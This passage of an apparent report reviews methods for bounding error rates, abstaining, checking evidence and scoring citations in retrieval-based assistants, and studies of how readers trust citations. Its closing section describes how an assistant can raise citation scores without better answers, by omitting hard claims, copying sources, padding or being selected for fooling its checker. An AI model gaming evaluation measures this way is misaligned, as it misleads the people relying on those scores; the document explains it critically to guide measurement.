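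The method needs a set of questions with known answers. The system answers each question, and the company records the answer's uncertainty score and whether the answer was right. For each possible threshold on the score, a program counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. It chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound below the company's limit. If no threshold qualifies, the program reports that the limit is unattainable.

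The more precise of their two bounds is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the exact probabilities of seeing a given number of errors. With *n* accepted answers and no errors, it reduces to:

> upper bound = 1 − *δ*^(1/*n*)

Here *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is too low, so *δ* = 0.05 gives 95% confidence. For 300 accepted answers without an error, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This is because if 1% of accepted answers were wrong, the chance of finding no error in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A single error would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three errors to about 2.6%. The paper's alternative, the Hoeffding bound, is easier to calculate but much looser, giving 7% for the same 300 error-free answers.

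The 1% bound holds only if the company fixed the threshold before seeing the results. If it tries ten thresholds and keeps the best one, that result may be due to luck. Dividing *δ* by ten corrects for this and raises the bound to about 1.8%. Showing that an error rate is very low also takes a very large test. To show that it is below 0.05%, as the $60,000 waiver requires, a company would need about 6,000 accepted answers without an error, so sending such claims to a lawyer is cheaper.

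Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven small open models, using semantic entropy from ten answers per question as the uncertainty score. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong 12.5% of the time if it answered everything. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, the results were:

| Error limit | Questions answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 83% | 9.1% |
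| 15% | 100% | 12.5% |

The 5% limit withheld right answers to about half of all questions, or roughly four and a half right answers for every wrong one it stopped. With a 10% limit, the ratio was about two and a half to one. These ratios depend mostly on how well the uncertainty score ranks answers, and the guarantee does not improve that ranking.

The experiments also depart from the proof, which assumes a list of thresholds chosen in advance and a correction for their number. The program instead tries every score in the test data and makes no correction. Dong and Shinnou justify this with a technique that tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, but their printed algorithm continues past failures and keeps the last threshold that passes. Error rates still stayed under the limit in most tests, and the exceptions came where the limit was barely attainable. For Vicuna-13B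 on common-sense questions, only 14 of 100 random splits of the data produced a threshold for the 5% limit, and errors in those averaged 5.5%. Some of those thresholds probably passed by luck.

Even a correct guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the test questions. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that the order in which questions arrive must carry no information about the errors. In a company, the order often does carry such information, because lawyers amend contracts, the provider updates the model, and staff ask harder questions once they trust the assistant with easy ones. Test questions also tend to come from documents that someone has already read and understood, since otherwise nobody would know the answers. If 300 test questions cover ten contracts, they are not independent, because one misfiled amendment could spoil thirty answers.

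The guarantee also covers only what the labels measure. Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. If a company's reviewers record whether A supports each claim, the outdated notice period counts as a success. The company then has a guarantee that claims are supported, which its managers may mistake for a guarantee that they are true.

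### Removing claims until the answer is safe

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) gives a guarantee for a whole answer by removing its least certain claims. The method uses conformal prediction, which Geissler and colleagues applied to search scores. It starts with answers whose claims people have checked and finds, for each answer, the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim.

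Suppose the assistant's claims about the exit charge, the notice period and the waiver score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. If reviewers judge whether the sources support each claim, only the waiver claim must be removed, so the lowest safe threshold is just above 0.40. If they judge whether each claim is true, the notice period claim must also be removed, which raises the threshold to just above 0.90.

With *n* checked answers and an accepted failure rate of *α*, the program sorts these thresholds from low to high and takes the one in position:

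> ⌈(*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 answers and *α* = 0.1, this is the 90th threshold. If the system removes every claim that scores below it, a new answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim, again provided that new answers resemble the old ones. An answer counts as a success even if the system removes everything from it, so the company should also track how much text remains.

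Mohri and Hashimoto assume that an answer is factual if each of its claims is. This ignores how claims depend on each other. If the system removes "The charge is 12% of remaining fees" but keeps "The company would therefore owe $60,000", the reader gets a conclusion without its basis. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this with a graph of which claims follow from which, and keeps a claim only with the claims it rests on. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this requires knowing the true dependencies, which may not be available in practice. The graph also would not stop the system from removing the correct waiver in the earlier example, because the 12% charge does not follow from the waiver, which is an exception to it.

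### Searching again

A system can look for more evidence before it drops a claim. Kamthan (2026) tested a simple version of this in *AB-RAG*. The system answers from five passages and calculates a confidence score, mostly from token probabilities or from agreement between three answers. If the score is below 0.6, it adds five passages and tries again, for up to three rounds.

On 200 TriviaQA questions, this raised the share of Claude Haiku's answers that matched the reference exactly from 35.5% to 40.0%. On questions that require several facts, the share barely changed, from 32.5% to 33.0%. The samples are small, so the trivia gain could be due to chance. The scores did identify bad answers. On the trivia questions, 58% of the 139 answers above the threshold matched the reference, and none of the 61 below it did. Some of those 61 may still have been right, since exact matching rejects "Wichita,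 Kansas" when the reference is "Wichita".

This loop searches again only when the model's confidence is low, so an assistant with high confidence in the 90 days would never search for the amendment. For questions about contracts, the assistant has to run that search every time.

### Checking whether the evidence is enough

A system can also decline to answer because the retrieved text is insufficient, however confident the model is. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it allows a plausible, definite answer to the question. Unlike a support check, this test needs only the question and the passages, so a system can run it before writing an answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

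The group also found that retrieval made models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 19%. Many of the extra answers were right, but when the context was insufficient, the models gave a wrong answer more often than they declined.

Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would discard many good answers, because leading models of the time were still right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Some of these answers came from the models' training, and others from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions or from passages that supplied one missing fact. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's own confidence in a logistic regression, and had the system decline to answer when the resulting score was too low. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the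 share of right answers among those given by up to 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions, though one weak model gained nothing on hard questions.

If a company requires a source for every claim, it should flag answers from the model's memory even when they are right. Like support checks, the sufficiency test doesn't detect when a source is wrong. Contract A alone is sufficient for the answer "90 days" because Joren and colleagues deliberately allow the context to contain a wrong answer. If the search returns both Contract A and the amendment, the contradiction can make the context insufficient, and the system may decline to answer when it should apply the amendment.

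Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, judge the evidence against an answer that the assistant has already written. A small model compares the answer with each passage separately and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The system summarises these estimates for the whole set, including the strongest support, the strongest contradiction and the disagreement between passages. A logistic regression then labels the answer "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". The system shows it only if the label is "supported" and the following score reaches a threshold:

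> score = *P*(supported) − *β* × uncertainty

The uncertainty term grows when passages conflict or the search looks unreliable, and *β* sets its weight. This is better than accepting a claim because one document supports it. If A supports 90 days and B plainly states 60, the conflict lowers the score. But the model reads one passage at a time, so it would probably miss an amendment that only replaces "the period in clause 9".

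Qiu and colleagues built 4,026 test cases from questions that require several facts, paired with evidence that was complete, partial, related but inadequate, irrelevant or contradictory. When each system answered 30% of the cases, 16% of SURE-RAG's answers lacked support, compared with 26% for a system that averaged the passages' scores and 32% for one that used the highest score. But at that setting, SURE-RAG also withheld at least 23% of the supported answers.

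At 50% coverage the risk rose to 36%, and at 70% to 55%, slightly worse than with the simpler methods. Much of this is due to the test. SURE-RAG found about 32 supported answers per 100 cases at both coverage levels, which suggests there were few more to find. If only a third of the answers have support, any system that shows half of them will have a risk of at least about a third.

SURE-RAG did much worse on answers the group had not constructed. On HaluBench, a collection of more natural examples, it scored 0.33 for detecting unsafe answers, while GPT-4o scored 0.74. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. A company would need to test the system on its own documents before relying on the 16% figure.

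### Training a model to decline

The model can also learn to decline by itself. In October 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, described a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and adjusts both for confidence. If *c* is the model's average token probability, from 0 to 1, the rewards are:

> right answer: 1 − 0.5 × (1 − *c*)²
>
> wrong answer: −1 − 0.5 × *c*²

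The penalty for a wrong answer is 1.405 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.045 at 0.3. The reward for "I don't know" depends on how the model does across 32 attempts at the same question. Suppose it declines 16 times and gets 4 of the other 16 attempts right. The method then calculates a probability of about 0.98 that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%, and gives each refusal a reward of 0.48. If 12 of those 16 answers had been right, each refusal would have received a penalty of 0.48, because answering would probably have been better.

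The group trained two small open models and tested them on three sets of questions with five retrieved passages each. The averages for Llama 3, worked out from the published scores, show what the refusals cost:

| Method, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 33 | 31 | 36 |
| Training that rewards only right answers | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| TruthRL, with fixed rewards for all three outcomes | 42 | 20 | 37 |
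| CalibraRL | 36 | 14 | 50 |

CalibraRL produced 18 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones than training that rewards only right answers, a tradeoff most companies would accept. Compared with TruthRL, an earlier method, it produced about six fewer of each, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The paper's "truthfulness" score doesn't reflect this tradeoff because it counts every refusal as a success, so a model that always declined would score 100%. With the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL produced more right answers than TruthRL (40 against 38) and fewer wrong ones (19 against 23).

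Calibration also improved. Averaged over the three sets, the expected calibration error fell from 0.30 to 0.22 for Llama 3 and from 0.40 to 0.26 for Qwen. Those errors are still too large for the company to treat the remaining answers' confidence as a probability. A company that rents a closed model cannot use the method.

Such a company can change the prompt. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) describes a system called CERTA that does this. CERTA measures how similar the question, the retrieved text and the answer are to each other. It then gives the model one or more of these similarity scores, with an explanation of what they mean for the model's certainty. The simplest version leaves out the scores and only asks the model to be honest about how certain it is.

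The test used 30 questions, each paired with relevant, incomplete and irrelevant text. With relevant text, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 30 confidently under an ordinary prompt and 12 under a version of CERTA. With incomplete text, the number fell from 19 to 6. The fall with incomplete text is mostly welcome, but the relevant text was supposed to contain a full answer, so some of the ten lost answers may have been useful. It is hard to know how many, because only six of the questions were factual and two of those had no definite answer. The other 24 concerned preferences, morals and whether the model would agree with a self-described expert.

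Di Scala and colleagues concluded that the simplest version was already sufficient. That is unsurprising, since similarity scores measure relevance at best.

### Sending claims to people

A reviewer needs the claim, the cited passage with enough surrounding text, and any later document on the same subject. The system should probably hide its score until the reviewer has reached a verdict. A lawyer who sees 0.98 beside "Notice is 90 days" may look less carefully, and the company then pays for a review that mostly repeats the checker's score.

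A company that reviews only flagged claims also misses its most serious errors, the false claims that the checker lets through. It can learn from these reviews how often the checker raises false alarms, which determines much of the reviewers' workload. But to estimate how many false claims get through, someone has to check a random sample of the claims that passed. If 300 such claims contain no errors, the calculation above puts the error rate below about 1% for the period and kinds of documents sampled. The verdicts on the sample can also be used for recalibration.

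### What readers do with citations and scores

Most claims never reach a human reviewer, so the reader is the last check. Citations are meant to let readers verify an answer, but this works only if they look at the sources and become more sceptical when a source does not support the claim.

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people recruited online ask a chatbot ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. A random subset of those who saw citations got links taken from other people's questions, which had nothing to do with the answer.

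Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for the participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. These effects are small, and the analysis makes them look more certain than they are, because it treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten.

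Participants rarely checked citations. They moved the mouse over one, which displayed its web address, in only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Even that figure overstates real checking, since they could see the address without reading the page. People who did look tended to trust the answer less, though they may have looked because they already doubted it. When they looked at a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from that in answers with no citation. Seeing the address of an obviously irrelevant link seems to be enough to cancel the trust the link would otherwise add.

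In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, chosen to represent American adults, answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. Adding reference links significantly increased their trust and their willingness to share the answer, and the increase was just as large when the links were broken, invalid or invented. The increase was larger among people with less education.

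Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with bad citations less than answers with good ones, while Li and Aral found no difference. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different kinds of bad citation. A web address taken from a different question often looks wrong at once, but an invented reference on the right topic does not. The citation to B for the exit charge also looks plausible, because B is a real amendment to the right contract.

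Li and Aral also tested a display similar to the marks in supervised generation, using colours to show how confident the AI was in parts of its answer. The colours made people trust the answer less. In the abstract, Li and Aral report this effect "whether that confidence is high or low", but participants saw either low-confidence marks alone or a mixture of low and high. The experiment therefore did not test answers with only favourable marks. The results suggest that a few orange passages can make readers doubt the whole answer, including the parts that are right.

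Lower trust is useful only if it applies to claims that are incorrect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants could not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. The researchers then compared how closely the participants' estimates and the model's confidence each matched the actual accuracy, and how well each separated right answers from wrong ones.

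People overestimated the models' accuracy and were worse than the models' own scores at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The overestimation is probably larger than in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions to cover all levels of confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to a more reliable chatbot would guess too high.

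The group then began some explanations with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. When this matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence here that marks can help readers, but they help only if the scores are informative. If the assistant expresses high confidence in the incorrect 90-day notice period, the error becomes more convincing.

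On balance, citations let readers catch errors but do little to make them look, and they raise trust either way. If managers checked as rarely as Ding and colleagues' participants, about 90 of every 100 wrong claims with a citation would pass without anyone seeing the source's address. Showing the quoted clause beside the claim would remove one obstacle to checking, but these experiments did not test that display.

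The participants also had little reason to check, because they lost nothing if an answer was wrong. A manager about to end a contract may read more carefully or be too busy to read at all. Bloomberg's trial of EvidenT involved real staff and real questions, but helpfulness ratings don't measure whether people noticed mistakes. A company can measure this by planting errors in a trial, such as the waiver after two missed deliveries, and counting how many readers report them.

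## How the quality of citations is measured

Few readers open the sources behind an answer, so a company that relies on citations has to test them itself. The two usual measures are citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to:

> citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations ÷ claims that need a source
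>
> citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

The assistant's answer about the supply contract has three claims and four citations. Source A supports the notice period and the exit charge, but source B does not support the waiver, so recall is 2/3. Both citations to A support their claims and neither citation to B does, so precision is 2/4. Only one of the three claims is true today, but recall and precision do not measure that.

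Measuring citation precision also requires a rule for citations that support only part of a claim. Suppose clause 9 of document A covers notice, and document B changes only "the period in clause 9" to 60 days. The answer "Notice is 60 days [A][B]" needs both documents to support it, so both citations count as correct.

### Search engines in 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang defined the two measures this way in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and applied them to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They put 1,450 questions to each, including old Google queries, new Reddit posts and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators judged the answers, treating every statement about the outside world as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

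Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Perplexity had the highest recall (68.7%) and YouChat the lowest (11.1%). Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%). These products have since changed or closed, so the figures are mainly a historical baseline.

The study also found that the engines with the most precise citations gave the answers that people rated least useful. The reported correlation of −0.96 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it matches the value calculated from only four pairs of averages, one for each engine. An example makes the pattern more plausible. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied two statements about biological evolution from web pages. Its citations were perfect, but it didn't answer the question. YouChat gave a relevant answer with no citations.

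SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of audit to medicine, using a language model to judge whether the web pages cited in medical answers support the statements in them. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports its result as half or more of a model's responses not being fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that valid links did not guarantee full support, even when models searched for sources first.

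That result is not directly comparable with the 51.5% for search engines, because a single unsupported statement fails a whole response. If each response had five statements with independent errors, only about half of the responses would pass even if 87% of statements were supported.

### ALCE: automating the two measures

Human judges are slow and expensive, so *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with an 11-billion-parameter entailment model in its ALCE benchmark. The systems under test answer 3,000 questions from three datasets, using 100-word passages.

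To calculate recall, ALCE joins all the passages cited for a sentence and asks the entailment model whether they establish it. The sentence scores 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, or if it has no citation. A citation scores 1 for precision if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- The cited passage does not support the sentence by itself.
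- The other cited passages still support the sentence without it.

The citation to B for the exit charge meets both conditions, since B does not mention the charge and A alone supports it. The citation to B for the waiver scores 0 because the waiver has no support. ALCE would therefore also give the answer a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 2/4, if the entailment model classified each case correctly.

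On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the 2023 version of ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 74% and a precision of 73%. Both fell to about 50% on questions from the Reddit forum for simple explanations. The automatic averages were close to those from human annotators, but individual automatic and human verdicts differed in about 15% of cases for recall and 22% for precision.

Gao and colleagues also measured correctness separately, by checking how many of the expected claims an answer contained. On the Reddit questions, ChatGPT included 19% of the expected claims when it answered from memory and 12% when it answered from retrieved passages, probably because some of the passages were irrelevant. But the answers from memory had much worse citations, which a program added afterwards. Their citation recall was only 16%, compared with 51% for the answers from passages.

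ALCE scores whole sentences, so the result can depend on how claims are divided into sentences. If the assistant had put the notice period and the waiver in one sentence, recall would have been 1/2 instead of 2/3. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes a later method, ALiiCE, that avoids this by splitting sentences into claims before calculating recall and precision. The survey also reports a move towards using large language models instead of entailment models as judges.

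### CiteEval: judging citations in context

A citation may be poor even when the cited passage supports the statement. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about Newton's first law of motion that cites a science-fiction film script. Because the script supports the statement, ALCE would accept the citation, even if the search had also returned a physics textbook.

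CiteEval shows the judge every passage the search returned, along with the question and the whole answer. The judge first decides which statements need a citation, then proposes changes to the citations, such as removing a misleading one or adding a more credible one. Finally, it rates the citations for each statement from 1 to 5. Missing evidence lowers the rating more than a redundant citation does.

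In the supply-contract answer, a judge would probably remove the citation to B for both the exit charge and the waiver. But the judge can change only the citations, so the outdated 90 days would stay in the text. CiteEval also exempts statements that come entirely from the model's memory, on the grounds that no retrieved passage could support them. That is reasonable for judging the choice of citations, but not for a company that requires a source for every claim.

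The best automatic version of CiteEval correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of whole answers, compared with 0.22 for ALCE's recall. This gap overstates the benefit of CiteEval's method. A different recall measure that also used GPT-4o as its judge reached 0.53, so much of the gain probably comes from the stronger model. The human raters also followed CiteEval's own guidelines, which gives it an advantage over measures designed for something else.

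Xu and colleagues also showed that a system's score can depend heavily on whether statements without citations are counted. LongCite-9B, a small model trained to cite, scored 0.84 out of 1 when they were ignored and 0.56 when they were included. Llama-3-70B scored slightly below GPT-4o when they were ignored and slightly above it when they were included. Longer answers tended to have a larger share of uncited statements, so ignoring those statements favors systems that write long answers.

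### Cited but Not Verified

The largest recent comparison of leading models comes from the consulting firm PwC. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write reports with citations. The paper describes a set of 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks.

A program extracts each citation from a report along with the sentences it appears to cover. If several sentences in a passage have no citation and the last one does, the program applies that citation to all of them. It then downloads the cited page and runs three tests on each pair of sentence and source:

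- The link works if the page returns readable content.
- The page is relevant if a language model judges that it covers the same topic as the sentence.
- The page supports the facts if a language model finds the sentence's facts, numbers and dates consistent with it. Missing, contradicted and uncertain facts all fail.

The table shows the results, with "reports produced" meaning the share of questions for which the model wrote a report with valid citations:

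| Model | Reports produced | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
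| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For all models except the three open ones (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B), links worked at least 94% of the time and at least 81% of pages were relevant, but support for the facts ranged from 39% to 77%. Similarly, all four links in the supply-contract answer would work and both documents are relevant, but only two of the four citations would pass the test for factual support. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

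Onweller and colleagues call the last test "factual accuracy", but it measures support, since a true statement fails if the cited page does not contain it. It is also stricter than citation precision because the program tests each source separately, so two pages that support a sentence only when combined both fail. Applying one citation to several earlier sentences may also link it to statements it was not meant to cover. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and the description does not make clear whether the same limit applied to the last test. If it did, facts further down the page would have counted as missing.

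The number of questions is also uncertain. A success rate of 83.3% is impossible with 130 questions per model, because 108 successful reports would give 83.1% and 109 would give 83.8%. All the published success rates fit 30 questions or a multiple of 30. If there were only 30, Pixtral Large's 51% could come from as few as five reports. The main figures for the other leading models probably rest on far more citations. The paper reports 1,272 cited statements for GPT-5 Mini and 2,159 link checks for GPT-5.4, though citations from the same report are likely to share the same faults.

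### More searching, less support

The PwC group then changed the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make for each report. The share of citations that supported the facts fell as the limit rose:

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
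| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The paper's abstract gives an average drop of "approximately 42%". This figure is in percentage points and is the average of a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its original score and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

Onweller and colleagues do not report how many citations these percentages are based on. The scores at two calls could come from very few, since 11 supported citations out of 14 would give GPT-5.4's score and 4 out of 5 would give Claude's. The real samples may be several times larger, but with five citations, one different verdict would change the score by 20 points. At 150 calls, the same arithmetic gives a minimum of 120 citations for GPT-5.4 but only 19 for Claude.

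GPT-5.4's decline between 10 and 150 calls is more convincing than its decline from the starting point, because the scores at 10 and 150 calls must both be based on at least 98 citations. But the score barely changed between 30 and 100 calls, then fell 20 points, and a few bad reports could have caused that last fall. Claude's decline is fairly steady, but may be smaller or larger than it appears.

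The group attributes this to models confusing facts when they have to combine too many sources. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A model that has read more pages may also write more sentences that combine information from several of them, and the scoring method counts those sentences as failures even when the pages together support them.

The study covers only the public web, not private document collections. A company's assistant usually has fewer sources to choose from, and its links seldom break. The assistant's support rate could be higher or lower than those in the table, so the company has to measure it on its own documents.

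### Quotations as evidence

A word-for-word quotation should be easier to check than a link to a whole page. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the quotations that models choose are enough to prove their claims. They had a model write 222 clinical questions answerable from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Fourteen models, some newer than those in the PwC study, received the same retrieved sections for each question and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short quotation attached to each clinical claim.

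Each claim then had to pass three checks in turn. It needed a citation, the quotation had to match the guideline apart from small differences in formatting, and a language model had to judge that the quotations alone supported every point of the claim. The results for seven of the models were:

| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | Including evidence found later |
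|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

Most failures were small. In one case, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation it chose gave the dose and the reason without the starting week. A nurse could not confirm the whole claim from that quotation, although the starting week might be elsewhere in the guideline.

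To find out how often that was so, the group had a model search the sections again for the missing evidence. This raised the share of supported claims from 37% to 85% for Claude Opus 5, which suggests that the model had mostly quoted too little rather than invented details. The 85% may be slightly too high, because software confirmed that the new quotations were exact but nobody separately checked that they supplied the missing evidence.

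The quotations were short partly because the instructions asked for a "short" passage. When the group asked instead for a passage that supports "every point" of a claim, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37% to 54% for Claude Opus 5 and from 76% to 88% for GPT-5.4. Quotations became about 27% longer on average across all models. Claude Opus 5's original 37% was the lowest of three runs, which averaged 41%. Some scores also depend on the judge. With Grok 4.3 as the judge, GPT-5.4's rate among claims with a matching quotation fell from 77% to 64%.

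The newest models were not always the best, and rankings differed sharply from those in the PwC study. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest support of PwC's 11 closed models but the highest of all 14 models here. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from second place to near the bottom, partly because it often failed to copy quotations exactly. Neither ranking is wrong just because they disagree, since the PwC study checks long reports against whole web pages and this one checks short answers against selected quotations. A company should choose the test that is closer to its own use, which for contracts is probably the one with short answers.

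### What the measures leave out

Citation recall does not measure how many of the relevant sources or facts a system found, despite its name. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* They asked five AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to storms in western Europe. An earlier review had identified 102 such articles.

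The best tool, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42 articles, and all five tools together found 57. Google's tool reported another 19 without naming them, so the combined total could be higher. A report based on Codex's 42 articles could have 100% citation recall and precision and still miss more than half of the literature.

Library access explained much of the gap. After one of the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles, and Claude Code went from 15 to 79. A company's assistant could have a similar problem if it has permission to read the folder with the original contract but not the one with the amendment, and its citations would look just as good as if it could read both.

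Recall and precision also don't measure the quality of a source. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Recall and precision address the second. The 2023 contract exists and supports the claim about 90 days' notice, but it is not adequate for the reader's purpose. Zhang and colleagues warn that a clinical claim fully supported by a guideline can be out of date if the guideline is.

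Even a current source may be poorly suited to the purpose. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles. The tools correctly identified the 18 that dealt with the Spanish plume in substance, but they also put between 40% and 79% of the other 84, which mention it only in passing, in the same group. CiteEval partly accounts for such differences by comparing a citation with the alternatives, but only among passages that the search returned.

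Recall and precision also don't measure how much work the reader must do to check a citation. A link to a 60-page contract scores the same as a link to the exact clause, if the contract supports the claim. The trained annotators who assessed the search engines needed about four minutes per answer, including the time to rate its style and usefulness. *Verifiable by Construction* comes closer to measuring this effort because the quotations have to prove the claim without the rest of the document, but the study did not time anyone. EvidenT's "groundedness" reflects the effort even less than recall and precision do, because an answer passes if it cites one useful document.

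### How to raise the score without improving the answer

Because the two measures ignore what is missing, a system can improve its score by writing less. The supply-contract answer shows how easily this works:

| Answer | Recall | Precision | Claims true today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 2/3 | 2/4 | 1 of 3 |
| Without the waiver | 2/2 | 2/3 | 1 of 2 |
| Without the waiver or the useless citation to B | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1 of 2 |
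| Only "Notice is 90 days [A]" | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0 of 1 |
| Original answer plus three accurate but irrelevant sentences copied from A | 5/6 | 5/7 | 4 of 6 |
| Correct answer on all three points, with the right citations | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3 of 3 |

The fourth answer is entirely wrong about the company's position today, yet it scores the same as the correct answer. If a company rewards its developers for higher recall and precision, they could build an assistant that leaves out the difficult parts of every question. In questions about contracts, those parts are often the exceptions.

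Shorter claims also score higher. In the clinical test, quotations fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's claims with fewer than 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. Simpler sentences are often better for the reader too, but the score rises even if the model simplifies a claim by leaving out a condition such as "in a row".

Copying a source works even better, as Gao and colleagues found when they used the first passage from the search as the answer and cited that passage. On ASQA, citation recall and precision were both 99.4%, compared with 74% and 73% for ChatGPT. The copied passage contained 35% of the expected short answers, not far below ChatGPT's 40%, and was recognizable as a copy mainly because it was much longer than a human answer. Copying only the first two sentences fixed the length and kept both citation scores at 98.7%, but the share of expected answers fell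 to 19%.

Using the automatic measure to choose answers can also inflate scores, though less obviously. The group had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In a sample from ASQA, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points, but recall as judged by human annotators rose by only 4.6. On the Reddit questions, automatic recall rose by 10.2 points and human-judged recall by 8.9. The answers did get better, but some of the apparent gain came from selecting answers that the entailment model wrongly accepted. A supervised generation system that rewrites answers until its own checker passes them has the same problem, so the company should measure the results with a different checker or with people.

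Padding can also raise an average score. According to Xu and colleagues, one existing measure gives the highest rating to every statement that doesn't need a citation, so an assistant could improve its score by repeating the question and adding polite remarks. Excluding those statements from the average removes this incentive, but excluding every uncited statement creates a worse one, because the assistant can then hide its weakest claims by leaving them uncited.

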